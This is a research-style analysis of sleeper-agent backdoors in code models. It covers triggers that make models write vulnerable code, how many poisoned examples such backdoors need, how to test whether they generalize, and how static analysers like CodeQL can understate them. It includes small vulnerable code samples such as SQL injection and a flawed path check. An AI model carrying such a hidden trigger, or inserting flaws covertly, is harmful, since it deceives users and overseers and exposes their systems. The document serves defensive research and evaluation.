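These results are strong evidence that year-triggered backdoors in small models are not inherently weak. Phi-4-mini is slightly larger than the student's 3-billion-parameter model, but its trigger gap was about 73 points, compared with 8 for the student's model. The two experiments used different prompts and scoring methods, which could explain part of the difference but hardly all of it. There is no rate for the unmodified Phi-4-mini, but most ordinary models write vulnerable code far less than 88% of the time.

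Small models can recognize a trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about a one-person replication, describes four Qwen2.5 models, the smallest with 0.5 billion parameters, that learned to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a particular word in brackets appeared. Bullwinkel and colleagues got the same kind of backdoor to work in a model about half that size. Writing vulnerable code is harder than repeating a phrase, because the model has to produce a working answer to each new request and fit a flaw into it.

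| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Triggered training examples | Payload | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | 0.5–7 billion | 200 | Fixed phrase | Phrase in at least 95% of answers |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 0.27–14 billion | About 1,300 | Fixed phrase | Phrase in 96.5–100% of answers |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | About 4 and 8 billion | About 3,500 | Vulnerable code | 88–92% of answers vulnerable |
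| Bowen and colleagues (GPT models) | Not public | 25–100 | One insecure setting | Most models did not learn it |

The table suggests that the number of triggered examples matters a lot when the payload is code, although the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. Controlled studies with other payloads support this. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 0.6 billion to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with a backdoor that made them produce gibberish. At every model size, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Wang, Yang and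 colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, also found that the absolute number of poisoned samples matters for models that summarize code.

The figure of 250 doesn't apply to code backdoors, because producing gibberish requires no skill and a pretraining document isn't equivalent to a fine-tuning example. But the finding affects how to interpret the weak results of Bowen and colleagues. Their 2% limit seems like a realistic level of contamination, but in a dataset of 5,000 examples it leaves only 100 from which to learn a difficult behaviour. At the same rate, a dataset ten times as large would provide 1,000.

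Chance also affects how well a model learns a backdoor, especially a small model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a backdoor, again with a payload other than vulnerable code, in three copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 that differed only in their random seed. Two learned it reliably, with success rates above 90%, but the third reached only 27% to 30%. An experimenter who trained only the third copy could have concluded that the model was too small. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the 5.3-point effect, given the student's five seeds, but all five runs could have shared another cause, such as too little training or unsuitable examples.

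The weak replications therefore show what a particular amount of training did to particular models. They don't rule out stronger results from a larger model or more triggered examples, and the models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* have already produced much stronger results.

The case for narrowness is stronger. On new prompts from their own dataset, those models had trigger gaps of about 73 to 82 points, excluding the Llama run with the doubtful figure. On the independently written Python tasks in the *FloatDoor* experiment, the gap was about 33 points. A drop like this is expected if a backdoor consists of particular habits, but the two experiments used different models and triggers, so the comparison is only suggestive. A fair test would give the same backdoored model both sets of prompts and report the results for each weakness class separately.

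## Whether the tests used unseen tasks, languages and weakness classes

A test prompt can be absent from the training data and still contain everything the model learned to respond to. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes an example from outside code generation, a backdoored classifier for prompt injections (text written to take over another model's instructions). The trigger in its training data was a reference to one RFC, a numbered document about how the internet works. References to other RFCs also activated the backdoor because they shared tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads, with the trigger. The backdoor did not generalize to structural patterns, so an experimenter who tested only new RFC numbers would have overestimated how far it generalized.

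### What each kind of test has to exclude

A test of new tasks should exclude exact duplicates of training prompts, prompts built from the same templates, and tasks whose insecure answer would contain the same vulnerable line. For example, "Write a login page for a bookshop" and "write a sign-in form for a library" are different requests, but the same database query answers both. A random split of one dataset doesn't exclude such overlaps, because near-duplicates end up in both the training and test sets. Taking the test tasks from an independent source, as *FloatDoor* did, is safer. Bowen and colleagues took their 100 held-out tasks from the same modified copy of the 2024 sleeper-agents data as their training examples.

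New weakness classes are harder to choose, because classes come in families. MITRE's *CWE-74* is the entry for injection in general, a "Class" in the list's terms, which is broader than the "Base" level of SQL injection. GCVE's *CWE 74*, a database copy of that entry, defines it as building a command, data structure or record from outside input without neutralizing the characters that could change how the next component reads it. SQL injection fits this definition, with a database as the next component. So does cross-site scripting, with the visitor's browser in that role. The relevant part of the hierarchy looks like this:

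```
CWE-707  Improper neutralization
└─ CWE-74  Injection
   ├─ CWE-79  Cross-site scripting
   └─ CWE-943  Injection into data queries
      └─ CWE-89  SQL injection
```

The list also has a simplified view, and there SQL injection sits directly under CWE-74, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. That makes the two flaws siblings. They can look almost the same in code as well:

```python
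query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
page  = "<p>Hello, " + name + "</p>"
```

A model that had learned only to insert a visitor's text directly into a longer string would write code vulnerable to both SQL injection and cross-site scripting. If an experimenter trained it on SQL injection and tested it on cross-site scripting, the insecure rate would be high, but this would provide almost no evidence about whether the model had learned a general rule.

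Choosing a class that is distant in the CWE hierarchy doesn't fully solve this, because the hierarchy groups weaknesses by the kind of mistake, and different mistakes can come from very similar code. Path traversal is in a different top-level branch (CWE-664) from injection, yet `open("uploads/" + name)` pastes in outside text just as injection-prone code does. A properly distant class needs to differ in both the kind of mistake and the code that produces it. Creating password-reset codes with a predictable random-number generator would qualify, as would skipping the check on a server's certificate, since neither involves pasting in outside text. The prompt also shouldn't name the flaw, which the prompts in Easley and Farquhar's JavaScript test did.

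Switching to a new language changes which flaws are possible. Most of the nine weakness classes in the Linux kernel experiment by Mada are memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer or freeing the same memory twice. Ordinary Python code rarely contains these, because the interpreter manages memory and raises an error when a program reads past the end of a list. Integer overflow mostly disappears too, since Python's integers grow as needed. Of the nine, only information exposure and race conditions would carry over easily. If a model trained to insert all nine in C inserted few of them in Python, the language alone could explain the drop. A fair language test therefore uses classes that occur naturally in both languages, such as SQL injection in Python and Go.

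Removing every example labelled with a given language could also easily leave some of that language in the dataset. TypeScript is JavaScript with type annotations, so a model trained on insecure TypeScript has effectively seen insecure JavaScript. Web code mixes languages within a single file, so a PHP training example may well contain JavaScript.

### What the published experiments held out

By these criteria, the existing experiments tested new tasks fairly often and a new language once, but none clearly tested a new weakness class.

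| Experiment | New tasks | New language | New weakness class | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | 100 tasks from the training dataset, all web applications | No | No, only cross-site scripting | How closely the test tasks resemble the training tasks |
| Easley and Farquhar | 32 hand-picked items | JavaScript | None identified | Whether JavaScript was missing from the backdoor training or only from the defence training; which test flaws also appeared in training |
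| Mada | 463 prompts under four new kernel file paths | No, the other languages appeared only without the trigger | No, all nine classes were in training and the payload was a canary | Whether the prompts contain real kernel code |
| The San José State replication | 120 prompts | None identified | None identified | Which of the eight tested classes were also in the training data |
| *The Trigger in the Haystack* | 3,000 prompts from the training dataset | None identified | None identified | How the increase divides among weakness classes |
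| *FloatDoor* | Independently written Python tasks | None identified | None identified | Which of the tested classes were also in the training data |

The original 2024 experiment is missing from the table because the later papers that describe it don't break its results down in this way.

Mada's test set included Python, JavaScript and Go only to check that the backdoor stayed inactive outside the Linux kernel. The training data also contained 775 fixes in those languages, all without the canary, so the models had learned not to add it there.

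The JavaScript test might have changed the weakness class as well as the language, since some of its flaws could have been rare or absent in the training languages. Listing the flaws in the training data and in the JavaScript test would show whether this happened, without any new training.

### A baseline for each weakness class

Even a weakness class distant from those used in training can give a misleading result if ordinary models already write insecure code for it most of the time. Suppose a backdoor makes a model write insecure code in half the cases where it would otherwise have written secure code. In a class with a 10% baseline, the insecure rate rises to 55%, an effect of 45 points. In a class with a 90% baseline, it rises to 95%, an effect of only 5 points. Comparing the two effects would suggest that the backdoor barely transferred to the second class, although it made the same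 share of otherwise secure code insecure in both.

Dividing the effect by the room that was available corrects for this:

> share of available room = (triggered rate − unmodified model's rate) ÷ (100% − unmodified model's rate)

On the corrected measure, both invented classes score 50%, and the backdoor in the San José State replication scores about 9%. But the unmodified model's rate in that replication, 42.3%, is an average over eight classes, and some of them could be close to 100% while others are close to zero. When the baseline is close to 100%, a small error in it changes the corrected measure a great deal. With a 95% baseline, an extra 2 percentage points of insecure code would count as 40% of the possible increase. Such classes are better left out of the test, or at least reported separately.

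Weakness classes with low baseline rates also require fewer prompts. Detecting a rise from 5% to 13% takes about 200 prompts per condition, while detecting an 8-point rise near 50% takes about three times as many.

### How many prompts a test needs

The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of prompts per condition:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true insecure rates with and without the trigger. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The replication's averages were 47.7% with the trigger and 39.7% without it:

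> n = 7.84 × (0.2495 + 0.2394) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 600

An experiment would need about 600 independent prompts in each condition to detect an 8-point gap reliably. With 120, it would detect a gap of that size only about 24% of the time. Detecting the 5.3-point backdoor effect would require roughly 1,400 prompts.

The problem gets much worse once the results are split by weakness class. If the 120 prompts divide evenly over the eight classes, each class has 15, and the 95% margin on its trigger gap in a single run is:

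> 1.96 × √[(0.2495 + 0.2394) ÷ 15] ≈ 0.35, or ±35 points

A single answer changes the rate for a class by nearly 7 points. A class with a measured gap of 30 points could have a true gap of zero, or the reverse. Picking out the class that looks most affected is also unsafe, because with eight independent tests at the 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is about one in three.

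These figures assume that the answers in the two conditions are independent. The student used the same prompts for both years, so much of the effect of prompts that invite insecure code cancels out. If the correlation between the two answers to a prompt were 0.5, about 300 prompts would be enough for the 8-point gap, and the margin for each class would shrink to about ±25 points. That margin is still far too wide to distinguish a weak backdoor that affects every class from a narrow one that affects a few.

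Strong backdoors are much easier to study because their effects can be detected with few prompts. The Phi-4-mini code models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* wrote vulnerable code about 88% of the time with the trigger and about 15% without it. With 15 prompts per class, that 73-point gap would have a margin of error of about ±24 points. The test set had 3,000 prompts, so a breakdown by weakness class would probably have been informative for all but the rarest classes.

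### Why new prompts help more than new seeds

The student trained five models with different random seeds and tested each on the same 120 prompts. The resulting 600 answers per condition match the number the formula requires, but they provide much less information than answers to 600 independent prompts would. If a prompt makes insecure code almost unavoidable, all five models will probably write it, and the fourth and fifth answers will add very little.

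In the replication, for example, the unmodified model's insecure rate was 42.3 ± 0.8% across repeated runs. If each run had used 120 fresh prompts, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The much smaller spread means that the model produces much the same results when given the same prompts again. It doesn't mean that 42.3% is accurate to within a point for requests of this kind in general.

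A standard correction for repeated measurements puts a number on the loss:

> effective number of prompts = total answers ÷ [1 + (seeds − 1) × ρ]

The correlation ρ measures how closely answers from two seeds match on the same prompt. Answers from extra seeds add as much information as new prompts when ρ is 0, and none when ρ is 1. The backdoored models' triggered rate was 47.7 ± 2.5%. If the 2.5 is a standard deviation, ρ is roughly 0.7, and the 600 answers give about as much information as 160 independent prompts. Unlimited seeds would raise that only to about 170.

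Multiple seeds are still necessary, because one copy of a model can fail to learn a backdoor that other copies learn well. The trigger gap was positive in all five seeds, which is good evidence that the training reliably produces a gap on those 120 prompts. It is weaker evidence about other prompts, and much weaker evidence about other weakness classes.

Easley and Farquhar's confidence intervals have the same limitation, because their repeated runs differed only in the order of the training data. The small test set would affect a breakdown by flaw most, since if eight flaws were equally common, each would have four items.

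### A test that would separate the two readings

A fairly small experiment could test whether a backdoored model has learned a general rule or a collection of particular habits. Experimenters would backdoor a model using two related weakness classes, such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in two languages, such as Python and PHP. They would then test it on new tasks in four groups, pairing trained or distant weakness classes with trained or new languages. The distant classes could be predictable reset codes, skipped certificate checks, weak password hashing and passwords written into source code. All four are possible in Python and PHP as well as in new languages such as Go and Java. The trigger phrase would stay the same throughout, and no prompt would name a flaw.

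The two readings predict different trigger gaps:

| Test group | If the model learned a general rule | If it learned particular habits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classes, trained languages | Large | Large |
| Trained classes, new languages | Large | Smaller, and largest where the code looks similar |
| Distant classes, trained languages | Large | Near zero |
| Distant classes, new languages | Large, perhaps somewhat reduced | Near zero |

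The same predictions hold for the backdoor effect, as long as it is measured against the available room.

Crossing language with weakness class makes a failure easier to interpret. Suppose the experimenters tested only distant classes in Go and found no gap. The trigger might not work in Go, or the model might insert only the two flaws it was trained on. With all four groups, they could check whether the trigger still produces SQL injection in Go. If it does, the missing gap must come from the change of weakness class. A model with the intermediate rule, mishandling outside input in any language, would show large gaps for the trained classes in every language and almost none for the distant ones. Adding path traversal as a fifth class, between near and distant, would help show how far such a rule extends.

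The experiment needs two comparison models. One is the unmodified model, which provides a baseline for every weakness class and language. The other is trained on the same examples with the years shuffled, so that secure and insecure answers are equally common for both years. Its training data has the same amount of vulnerable code as the backdoored model's, but no trigger to learn. Bowen and colleagues' control runs, by contrast, contained no deliberately vulnerable code.

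The shuffled model matters most for the distant classes. Its trigger gap should be about zero everywhere, but its overall insecure rate could rise well above the unmodified model's, since training on insecure code can change a model's behaviour broadly. If the backdoored model wrote more predictable reset codes than the unmodified model, and the shuffled model did so to the same extent in both years, training on insecure code would explain the increase. If the backdoored model had learned a general rule tied to the trigger, it would show a trigger gap that the shuffled model lacks.

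About 200 prompts per group would be enough for a useful answer. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on each group's trigger gap would be at most about ±10 points, and the experiment would have 80% power to detect a 20-point difference between two groups' gaps. Four groups, two years and three models would require 4,800 answers per seed. The 200 prompts for distant classes would be split among four classes, so the margin for any one class would be about ±20 points. Any extra budget would be better spent on additional distant classes than on more prompts from the same four, for the same reason that new prompts are more useful than new seeds.

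One limitation of this design is that the distant flaws might be harder to write, so the model could show a small gap because it lacks the skill, even if it had learned a general rule. Training a second backdoored model with the classes swapped would test for this. If that model readily wrote predictable reset codes under the trigger after learning from direct examples, difficulty would not explain why the first model failed to write them. The swap would also show whether transfer works in both directions. A model trained on weak password hashing might start to write code vulnerable to SQL injection even if the reverse did not happen.

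## Whether static analysis can measure inserted vulnerabilities

An experiment on a code backdoor can produce thousands of programs, more than most research groups can read, so many groups use a static analyser to count the vulnerable ones. *FloatDoor* and *The Trigger in the Haystack* both used CodeQL, and their trigger gaps are some of the best evidence that these backdoors work on new tasks.

Those gaps are differences in how many programs CodeQL flagged, not necessarily in how many were vulnerable. Every static analyser misses some vulnerable programs and flags some secure ones, and its error rates depend on the programming language and the weakness class. A test of generalization changes both, so the gaps could partly reflect differences in CodeQL's error rates.

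### How CodeQL and Semgrep work

This small web application contains a SQL injection flaw:

```python
from flask import Flask, request
import sqlite3

app = Flask(__name__)
db = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")

@app.route("/user")
def show_user():
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return str(db.execute(query).fetchall())
```

According to GitHub's *About CodeQL*, CodeQL first turns source code into a relational database with a row for every expression and statement. It reads the source files directly for interpreted languages such as Python, while for compiled languages it monitors the normal build and collects information about each file as the compiler processes it. The database also records the order in which statements can run and where each value can go next.

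CodeQL then runs queries on this database, each for a particular kind of flaw. A typical query for SQL injection has a list of sources, where outside data enters a program, and a list of sinks, operations that are dangerous if outside data reaches them. In the example, the source is `request.args`, which holds whatever the visitor typed, and the sink is the command text that the program passes to `db.execute`. CodeQL looks for a path from the source to the sink and finds one through `name` and `query`.

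Finally, CodeQL reports the path as an alert that lists the lines along it. If the program had sent `name` to the database separately from the command, no path would lead from the visitor's text to the command, and CodeQL would raise no alert.

Semgrep parses source files without needing a build, and mainly matches patterns in the structure of the code. A simple rule might report every call to `execute` whose argument is a string joined to a variable. That rule would miss the flaw above, because the program joins the string and the variable on one line and calls `execute` on the next. It could also flag a harmless command that includes a table name chosen by the programmer.

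More elaborate Semgrep rules avoid some of these mistakes. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) explain in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* that Semgrep can track constant values and that some of its rules follow outside data through a single file. Of the 170 rules they ran on C and C++ code, 29 followed data this way and 141 searched for patterns.

### What the tools miss

CodeQL works best on complete projects, but a model's answer is often a single function with no surrounding project. GitHub's *Creating CodeQL databases* says the code should be ready to build, with its dependencies installed. Even real projects can fail to meet this requirement. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* used a collection of 213 known Java vulnerabilities, but only 167 of the vulnerable project versions built successfully and produced a report. *SymLift* (2026) notes that code can parse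 correctly and still lack information an analyser needs, for example because the functions it calls are defined elsewhere. *The Language of Security* (2026) made its snippets functional before running CodeQL on them.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, describe a standalone function that runs a backup script whose name the caller supplies. They count this as command injection because nothing checks what the script contains. CodeQL reported nothing, possibly because the code includes no web request or other obvious source of outside data. The task asked for a function that runs a given script, though, so another reviewer might not call this a flaw.

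Experimenters also have to decide how to count answers that the analyser could not process properly. In the study by Tang and colleagues, every Semgrep run was marked as successful, but 79% of the cases came with parser or timeout warnings. In 109 cases Semgrep scanned no files, and these were counted as having no flaws. Suppose half of a backdoored model's triggered answers are vulnerable, but the analyser fails on 30% of them and the experimenters count those as secure. Even if the analyser classifies the rest correctly, the measured insecure rate will be 35%. If such failures are common in C and rare in Python, a backdoor that works equally well in both languages will seem weaker in C.

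Unfamiliar libraries cause similar problems. If the web application above used a company's own `company_db` module in place of `sqlite3`, the visitor's text would still reach the database, but CodeQL's list of sinks might not include the `company_db` call that receives it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) notes that fixed lists of sources and sinks cause both missed flaws and false alarms. A model writing in a new language also uses different libraries, which the analyser may cover better or worse.

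Logic flaws are harder still, because they may not involve a dangerous operation at all:

```python
@app.route("/invoice/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    return render_invoice(Invoice.query.get(number))
```

A web application might let any logged-in customer read another customer's invoice by changing the number in the address. The database call is safe, but the code doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the person asking for it. To notice this, a reviewer has to know who should be able to see an invoice, and the code doesn't contain that information. Lunghi and colleagues list missing authorization checks and business logic flaws among the problems that pattern-based rules cannot detect.

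Static analysers lack suitable rules for some weakness classes, so their recall for those classes is zero. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that CodeQL covered only some of the classes it wanted to test. It used a language model to look for a list of classes, including missing authentication for an important function. Coverage also varies between tools. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) counted 31 rules for C and C++ in the analyser Snyk Code and 23 in CodeShield.

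### 1,080 programs checked by hand

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) measured how often CodeQL and Semgrep are wrong about code from a language model. The study used 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task was meant to test for one weakness class. One reviewer read every program, and another independently read one program per task. The two agreed closely (Cohen's κ = 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). The reviewers found the intended weakness in 39% of the programs.

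| Method | Recall | Precision | Programs classed as secure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeQL | 0.34 | 0.67 | 80% |
| Semgrep | 0.54 | 0.52 | 60% |
| Human reviewers | – | – | 61% |

Semgrep flagged almost as many programs as the reviewers did, but it misclassified many individual programs. Its recall and precision imply that it missed about 190 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about 210 secure ones. These errors nearly cancelled out because 39% of the programs were vulnerable. With the same error rates, Semgrep would flag about 34% of programs if 10% were vulnerable, and about 50% if 80% were. Matching totals on one set of programs are therefore no reason to trust Semgrep's total on a set with a larger or smaller share of vulnerable programs.

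One tool flagged 34% of the vulnerable programs and the other flagged 54%. Both flagged the same 30%, so at least one tool flagged 58% (34% + 54% − 30%), only 4 percentage points more than the second tool alone. Neither tool flagged the remaining 42%.

Firouzi and Ghafari also report that 61% of CodeQL's verdicts matched the reviewers', which doesn't follow from their other figures. With a recall of 0.34, CodeQL correctly flagged 13.3% of all programs (0.34 × 39%). With a precision of 0.67, it must have flagged 19.8% in total, so 6.5% were false alarms. That leaves 54.5% of programs correctly classed as secure:

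> agreement = 13.3% + 54.5% ≈ 68%

For Semgrep, the same calculation gives about 63%, while the reported figure is 65%. Agreement with the reviewers is not very informative here, because a tool that never flagged anything would have agreed with them 61% of the time.

The recall figures may not apply to other code, because GPT-4o had criticised and revised its own programs before the researchers tested them. This may have removed some of the obvious flaws and left the subtler ones. The reviewers also looked only for the weakness each task was meant to test, so an alert about another weakness could be correct even in a program they had labelled secure.

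### What a fivefold increase looks like

If the experimenters know an analyser's recall and false-positive rate, they can work out what it will report for any true insecure rate. Let p be the true rate and q the share of programs the analyser flags:

> q = recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

The first term covers the vulnerable programs that the analyser catches, and the second covers the secure programs it wrongly flags. In the study by Firouzi and Ghafari, 61% of the programs were secure and CodeQL wrongly flagged 6.5% of all programs, so its false-positive rate was about 0.11.

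Suppose a trigger raises the true insecure rate from 10% to 50%. With these error rates, CodeQL would report:

> without the trigger: 0.34 × 10% + 0.11 × 90% = 13.3%
>
> with the trigger: 0.34 × 50% + 0.11 × 50% = 22.5%

A fivefold increase, as large as the biggest reported for the 2024 experiment, would appear as a 1.7-fold increase. Much of the distortion comes from the untriggered programs, where about three quarters of the alerts would be false. Ratios are especially sensitive to false alarms, which inflate the smaller number proportionally more. The ratio would be even smaller with Semgrep, which would show a rise from about 34% to 43%.

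The difference between the two conditions is easier to interpret than the ratio. If the error rates are the same with and without the trigger, then:

> observed gap = (recall − false-positive rate) × true gap

For CodeQL, this is 0.23 × 40 = 9.2 points. Semgrep has higher recall but also a false-positive rate of about 0.32, so its multiplier is 0.22, almost the same as CodeQL's. Recall alone therefore doesn't show which tool is better at detecting a backdoor.

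Experimenters can also run the calculation backwards to estimate the true rate:

> p = (q − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

An observed rate of 22.5% gives an estimate of (0.225 − 0.11) ÷ 0.23, or 50%. Recovering a trigger gap this way requires recall and the false-positive rate to be the same in both conditions, and recovering the backdoor effect requires them to be the same for both models. Dividing by 0.23 also magnifies uncertainty, turning a 3-point error in the observed rate into a 13-point error in the estimate.

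An experiment that uses an inaccurate analyser therefore needs many more prompts. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, detecting a true rise from 10% to 50% would take about 17 prompts per condition with perfect scoring and about 270 with CodeQL's error rates.

The correction fails completely when recall and the false-positive rate are equal, because the analyser then flags vulnerable and secure code equally often. Tang and colleagues found nearly equal rates when they tested analysers on 20,000 cases from open-source C and C++ projects. Half the cases had a known vulnerability, and half were versions in which developers had fixed one. The 2026 release of CodeQL flagged 20.7% of the vulnerable versions and 21.3% of the fixed ones. Semgrep flagged 46.5% and 47.9%, respectively.

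These results partly reflect how the researchers scored the tools. They counted any security alert in the files that the fix had changed, even if it was unrelated to the known vulnerability. In one case from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic between servers, they credited CodeQL for alerts in one file when the actual repair was in another. A short answer from a model leaves less room for unrelated alerts, so the same tools should do better on it. But the problem still matters for backdoor experiments, because *The Language of Security* also counted a snippet as vulnerable if CodeQL reported any weakness in it.

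### How recall varies by language and weakness class

Recent estimates of CodeQL's recall range from 0.10 to 0.91:

| Source | Code | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Python by GPT-4o | 0.34 | About 0.11 |
| Dai and colleagues | Python by a version of the Mistral model | 0.10 | 0 |
| *QLCoder* | Known vulnerabilities in Java projects | 0.20 | Not given |
| Tang and colleagues | Known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects | 0.21 | 0.21 |
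| *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* | Generated programs, half of them flagged | 0.91 | About 0.05 |

The rows differ in much more than language, so they don't show that CodeQL is worse at Java than at Python. The figure from Dai and colleagues is based on only 21 vulnerable programs, of which CodeQL found 2, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. *QLCoder* (2025) gives a recall of 20.0% on a larger sample of 130 known vulnerabilities, but those were in full projects, not short answers from a model.

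The recall of 0.91 in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) probably overstates how many flaws CodeQL catches in ordinary use. The researchers inspected 40 programs, half of which CodeQL had flagged, and found real flaws in 19 of the flagged programs and 2 of the others. If CodeQL flagged only 10% of all the generated programs, a much larger share of the flaws would be in unflagged programs, and the same results would imply a recall of about 51%.

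These researchers used 29 official queries and 12 written for particular test scenarios. Tailored queries can make a large difference. *QLCoder* describes a system that writes a CodeQL query for each known vulnerability, and it succeeded for 64.6% of the path traversal flaws and 50.0% of the cross-site scripting flaws. An experimenter could likewise write queries for the flaws in the backdoor's training data. This would improve scoring on tasks the model was trained on, but it would widen the difference in recall between the trained and held-out classes unless the held-out classes had equally tailored queries.

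Some static analysis tools can't analyze certain languages at all. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) notes that CodeQL does not support PHP, so it could not score a backdoor trained or tested on PHP. If an experimenter counted the PHP files as having no alerts, the backdoor would appear to have no effect in that language.

Detection can differ just as much between weakness classes. Dai and colleagues ran three analysers on the same model's answers to 1,140 Python tasks. CodeQL flagged about 1% of them, Bandit 25% and Bearer 35%. Bearer reported 200 cases of broken or risky cryptography, while Bandit found no cases of two other classes, weak hashing and password hashing that is too easy to reverse by brute force. An experimenter who used only Bandit to test whether a backdoor transfers from SQL injection to weak password hashing could find no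 transfer only because Bandit was unable to detect the new flaw.

The share of insecure programs that static analysis catches also depends on the test tasks. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on working Python programs written by three models. Together, the tools flagged only 4–6% of the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus, where many of the flaws have no recognizable pattern in the code, but 80–94% on RiskyPy, whose creators chose tasks because these tools raised alerts on the solutions.

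RiskyPy's high recall was of limited use for measuring changes in the share of insecure programs. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the model with the highest recall, the tools flagged 94% of the insecure programs but also about 86% of the secure ones. A rise of 40 percentage points in the insecure share would therefore raise the flagged share by only about 3 points.

In *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation*, Basic and Giaretta (2026) reviewed 21 studies of vulnerabilities in generated code and declined to compare their rates because the tasks, datasets and testing methods were too different. A static analysis tool's recall in one study likewise cannot be assumed to hold in another, so experimenters need to measure it on the languages and weakness classes in their own test.

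### When uneven recall looks like failed transfer

Suppose a backdoor raises the insecure rate from 10% to 50% in two weakness classes, one that it was trained on and one that it wasn't. The transfer is perfect. The analyser has a false-positive rate of 0.05 for both classes, but it catches far more of the flaws in the trained class. All the figures here are invented:

| Weakness class | Recall | Flagged without the trigger | Flagged with the trigger | Observed gap |
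|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained | 0.80 | 12.5% | 42.5% | 30 points |
| Held-out | 0.10 | 5.5% | 7.5% | 2 points |

Anyone who trusted these results would conclude that the model had learned a narrow habit. More prompts wouldn't correct this mistake. Reliably detecting the 2-point gap would take about 2,400 prompts per condition, and the experimenter would still think the effect was tiny.

One argument that real backdoors are narrow is that the trigger gap was much smaller on the independent tasks in *FloatDoor* than in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The same problem weakens this argument. The smaller gap could mean that the backdoor works less well on unfamiliar tasks, but it could also come from CodeQL.

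The share of programs that CodeQL flags is a weighted average of its recall and its false-positive rate, so it can't exceed the recall if CodeQL flags vulnerable code more often than secure code. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, CodeQL flagged about 88% or more of the triggered programs, so its recall for those flaws must have been at least about 0.88. In *FloatDoor* it flagged 49.0%, which requires a recall of only 0.49. If the recall there was 0.54 and the false-positive rate 0.08, true insecure rates of 90% with the trigger and 17% without it would produce observed rates of about 49% and 16%, very close to the published ones. The true gap would then be 73 points, as large as the gap for Phi-4-mini in the other experiment.

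The smaller gap in *FloatDoor* is weak evidence that the backdoor was narrow, because we don't know CodeQL's recall on each set of tasks. A difference in recall could have made the gap smaller, though there is no evidence that it did.

### What a large gap still shows

Static analysis is practical to run on every answer, and anyone with the same programs, software version and rules can check the result. Human reviewers are slower and can disagree with one another. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* uses CodeQL as a scalable and reproducible way to compare many programs under one procedure, but acknowledges that it cannot prove a program secure.

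The share of code that static analysis flags can depend heavily on the setup. On almost the same C and C++ cases, a 2021 CodeQL setup flagged 7% and a 2026 setup flagged 21%, although the newer setup was no better at separating vulnerable code from fixed code. Tang and colleagues also changed the rules and the method of reading the code, so they don't attribute the increase to the software release alone. An experimenter who scored the unmodified model with one setup and the backdoored model with the other could find a backdoor effect where none existed.

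If the setup is the same throughout, a large positive gap is good evidence of a backdoor. When recall and the false-positive rate are each the same in both conditions, and recall is higher than the false-positive rate, errors can only shrink the gap. The true trigger gap in *FloatDoor* would then be at least 33 points, even if CodeQL's recall was poor. A small gap is much less informative, since either a weak backdoor or an analyser with low recall could produce it.

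The assumption of equal errors can fail, however, because the trigger may change the kind of flaw as well as the number of flaws. For example, a model might write vulnerable code 40% of the time with or without the trigger, but its flaws might be more obvious when the trigger is present. If the analyser's recall is 0.80 for flaws written with the trigger and 0.30 for those written without it, and its false-positive rate is 0.05 in both cases, it will flag 35% of the triggered programs and 15% of the rest. In this invented example, the analyser reports a 20-point trigger gap even though the insecure rate is the same. Deliberately inserted flaws can also be harder to detect than accidental ones, so recall measured on ordinary code may not apply to a backdoored model.

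Experimenters can check the assumption by reading a random sample of programs from each condition, including programs the analyser did not flag, and calculating recall separately for each weakness class. Estimating a recall near 0.5 to within 10 percentage points requires about 100 vulnerable programs. If only 10% of the untriggered programs are vulnerable, experimenters would have to read about 1,000 of them to find that many.

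## Whether other ways of scoring do better

Experimenters can also score a backdoored model's code with an LLM judge, a test that attacks the running program, an expert reviewer or a canary. These methods disagree most about code that looks protected but isn't. This invented function should serve files from one folder only:

```python
@app.route("/report")
def report():
    path = os.path.abspath("/srv/reports/" + request.args["name"])
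    if not path.startswith("/srv/reports"):
        abort(403)
    return send_file(path)
```

The usual path traversal attack, a request for `../../etc/passwd`, returns an error. But the check has no slash after `reports`, so it also accepts neighbouring folders whose names begin with `reports`, and a visitor can download `../reports-private/salaries.pdf`.

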